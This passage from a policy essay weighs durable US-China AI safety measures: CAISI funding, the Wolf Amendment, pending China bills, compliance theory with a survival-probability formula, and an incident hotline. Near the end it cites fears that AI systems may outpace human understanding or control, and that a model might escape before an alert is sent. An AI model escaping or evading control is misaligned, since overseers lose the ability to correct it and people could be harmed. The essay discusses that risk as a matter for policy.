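Funding may matter as much as new law. The Asia Society reports that CAISI's agreements with AI companies have strengthened the case for a much larger budget, because CAISI now has to evaluate systems that cost billions of dollars to train. An incident office would cost far less, but it should start work before the budget year that begins in October 2028, because Congress often opens the year with a stopgap law, which usually does not let agencies start new programmes.

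Congress can also block cooperation. Since 2011, a budget provision known as the Wolf Amendment has restricted NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China. Obama's Justice Department argued that the restriction could not stop the science office from conducting diplomacy for the president. The office hosted Chinese officials anyway, and Congress's auditors found that it had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the visit. The provision has remained in force under every president since because Congress keeps renewing it.

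The same budget bill funds CAISI's parent agency. Congress could therefore stop CAISI from meeting Chinese testing bodies by adding a few words to that bill, whatever Trump and Xi had agreed. A different bill funds the State Department, which is another reason to put the channel there.

Most of the current bills on China and AI, such as the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, are about competition. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills would not stop an incident channel from working, but Beijing might suspend the dialogue in response. Keeping the channel's daily work separate from the dialogue would reduce the damage from a suspension.

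### Does a measure last because it asks for little?

The strongest objection to choosing measures by their durability is that governments keep most of their agreements because most require little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They measured an agreement's depth by how far it moves a government from what it would have done anyway. Governments have more to gain by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishments to hold.

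A simple calculation shows why elections make this worse. Suppose a government would gain g, once, by breaking an agreement, and gains c every year while the agreement lasts. If the agreement has a chance s of surviving each year, the future benefits are worth on average:

c × s / (1 − s)

A government benefits from breaking the agreement if it would gain more by cheating than the agreement's future benefits are worth. When the yearly chance of survival is 90%, the future is worth nine years of benefits, but at 50% it is worth only one. A government that could gain five years' worth of benefits by cheating would therefore keep the agreement at 90% and break it at 50%. An election that might bring in a hostile president lowers the chance of survival for both countries, which weakens the most ambitious agreements first.

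By this standard, several of the measures that look most durable, including the Lima sentence, achieve very little. Prescott (2026) makes a similar complaint about the September summit in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*. He thinks history may remember the summit as a fatal blunder because governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action". Kimmel adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing, such as wanting another line in a summit document or wanting to look like a responsible power.

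The objection is weaker against an incident channel, because a warning can prevent a misunderstanding even when it restrains nobody. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) treats the 2026 arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other. She says they are not arms control, because they don't slow AI development and include no way to verify or enforce them.

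But using the channel has a drawback, since a warning can embarrass the government that sends it. War on the Rocks also observes that Beijing does not seem to share the American expectation that a hotline message deserves a swift reply. Even if neither side ever closed the line, a government could easily gain more from staying silent than from sending one warning. Regular test messages make silence easier to notice, though they can't prove that either side is reporting everything.

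Supporters also hope that modest measures will lead to larger ones. Karson and Koh want a channel that can expand, and MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might follow once the two sides trust each other more. There is little support for this hope in the record on AI so far. Sullivan hoped to build on Lima, but the two governments added nothing to it for at least eighteen months. A modest channel is still worth having, even if it leads to nothing larger, because it could help contain accidents.

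### Binding rules that would go out of date

More ambitious AI terms would also become outdated quickly. Ruhl warned in 2024 that measures tied to current capabilities would stay relevant for no more than a few months. Washington had to rewrite its October 2022 chip limits after only a year. It could do that alone, but changing a number in an agreement with China would need Beijing's consent, and if the agreement were a treaty, it might also need another Senate vote.

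Negotiators could reduce this problem by making the procedure binding and leaving technical details, such as which kinds of accident to report, to a list that specialists revise every year. The agreement might require each government to keep an officer on duty and acknowledge alerts within an hour. Karson and Koh also want provisions for renewal, which would force both sides to check whether the channel still worked. A renewal date in late 2030 would be much safer than one in early 2029, because a new administration might not have formed a view in its first months and could let the agreement expire.

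The Center for American Progress thinks the two countries most need to discuss slowing AI development, which a procedure of this kind cannot do. It fears that AI systems may soon improve faster than people can understand or control them. If they do, an alert sent after a model has escaped may come too late. In September 2026, Bessent rejected a pause, saying "the Chinese won't pause". Downs and colleagues' argument suggests that an agreement to pause would need strong enforcement, which neither government has proposed.

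The Center proposes a step between a hotline and a pause. The two countries would define now what counts as a "genuine security threat" serious enough to require slowing development later. The phrase comes from a Chinese state television commentary, so there may be some common ground. The definition would require little of either country until such a threat appeared, which is a reason to expect a new president to keep it. But it would leave the hardest decision to whoever was in power then.
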